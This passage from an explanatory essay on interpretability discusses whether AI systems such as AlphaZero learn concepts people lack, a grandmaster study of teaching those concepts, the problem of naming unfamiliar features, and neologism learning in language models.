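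The agreement has limits. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another grandmaster-level chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, although deeper layers may also discard information the network no longer needs to choose a move.

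In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They tried to find directions in its activation space along which the continuation it chose after its search scored higher than the ones it rejected. They kept a direction only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right move in positions that illustrated the concept, could learn to play some of these positions by training on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could, which left about one in 57 of the original candidates.

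Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
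| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying had made no difference and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more would have been rises about 5 per cent of the time. The study also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, though they think this less likely with such experienced players.

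The ideas were unusual. In one position, most players would use a rook to press the attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero withdrew its queen and regrouped on the other side of the board. One grandmaster called part of another plan "not natural".

The results support Wentworth's view that people can learn a machine's concepts once they pay attention to them. But the grandmasters and AlphaZero see the same board, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could learn concepts that depend on different inputs. Schut and colleagues also selected concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another network. Some of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, but others may have been useful concepts that are hard to learn. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) contrasts AlphaZero with AlphaFold,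 which predicts protein shapes better than people can but hasn't yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

### Features that have no name

Someone may be able to learn a concept that they don't yet use. Honeybees dance to tell one another where to find nectar. Harwood points out that people can learn what the dance means, but that learning it took researchers years of study and is useful only to someone who wants to understand bees. Similarly, the grandmasters could evidently learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but anyone who assumed the grandmasters already used those concepts would have predicted their moves badly. An interpretability researcher may also find a network using concepts that the researcher hasn't learned yet.

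*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that a more advanced system is most likely to go beyond human concepts in theoretical subjects and in activities that people have never taken up. People's concepts in fundamental physics have changed almost completely since ancient Greece, and a more advanced system might change them again. It might also invent concepts for new activities, just as people formed the concept of a pawn only once there was chess. It would gain little by replacing the features people use to recognise dogs, since there may be no better way to recognise them.

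A researcher may give an unfamiliar feature the nearest available name, even when that name fits poorly. Suppose a researcher who knows only the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" examines the player for which the middle of the board matters. One of its features is active for the 16 middle squares. The label "top half" matches the feature on only 18 of the 36 squares, the 8 middle squares in the top half and the 10 edge squares in the bottom half. Predicting that the feature is never active would be right for more squares, 20. On a board this small, the researcher can map the active squares and see the pattern. No such map exists for a feature of a large language model, which may depend on an enormous number of possible texts.

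Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not have a natural description in human terms. They note that most interpretability research deals with concepts people readily understand, leaving the others underexplored. One approach is to invent words for these other concepts. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word, until using the word reliably produces some behaviour. Researchers can then ask the model what the word means.

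*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a new word that made a model answer in a single sentence. The model gave "lack" as a synonym for the word. Asking the model for "a lack answer" made its replies much shorter, even though the synonym makes little sense to a person.

An explanation of a feature can also sound sensible but be wrong, so researchers need a way to test their understanding. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that they try to predict the feature's value on new examples. For machine discoveries in science, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the harder test of whether people who have learned the new idea can solve problems they couldn't before. The grandmasters took a test of this kind without needing a name for what they had learned.

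Such tests take time. If a tenth of the 131,072 features in a dictionary had no human name, and a researcher needed one hour to learn each of them, the work would take more than six years of full-time study. The researcher would also have to check first that each feature was worth learning, since many do not reappear when someone retrains the dictionary.
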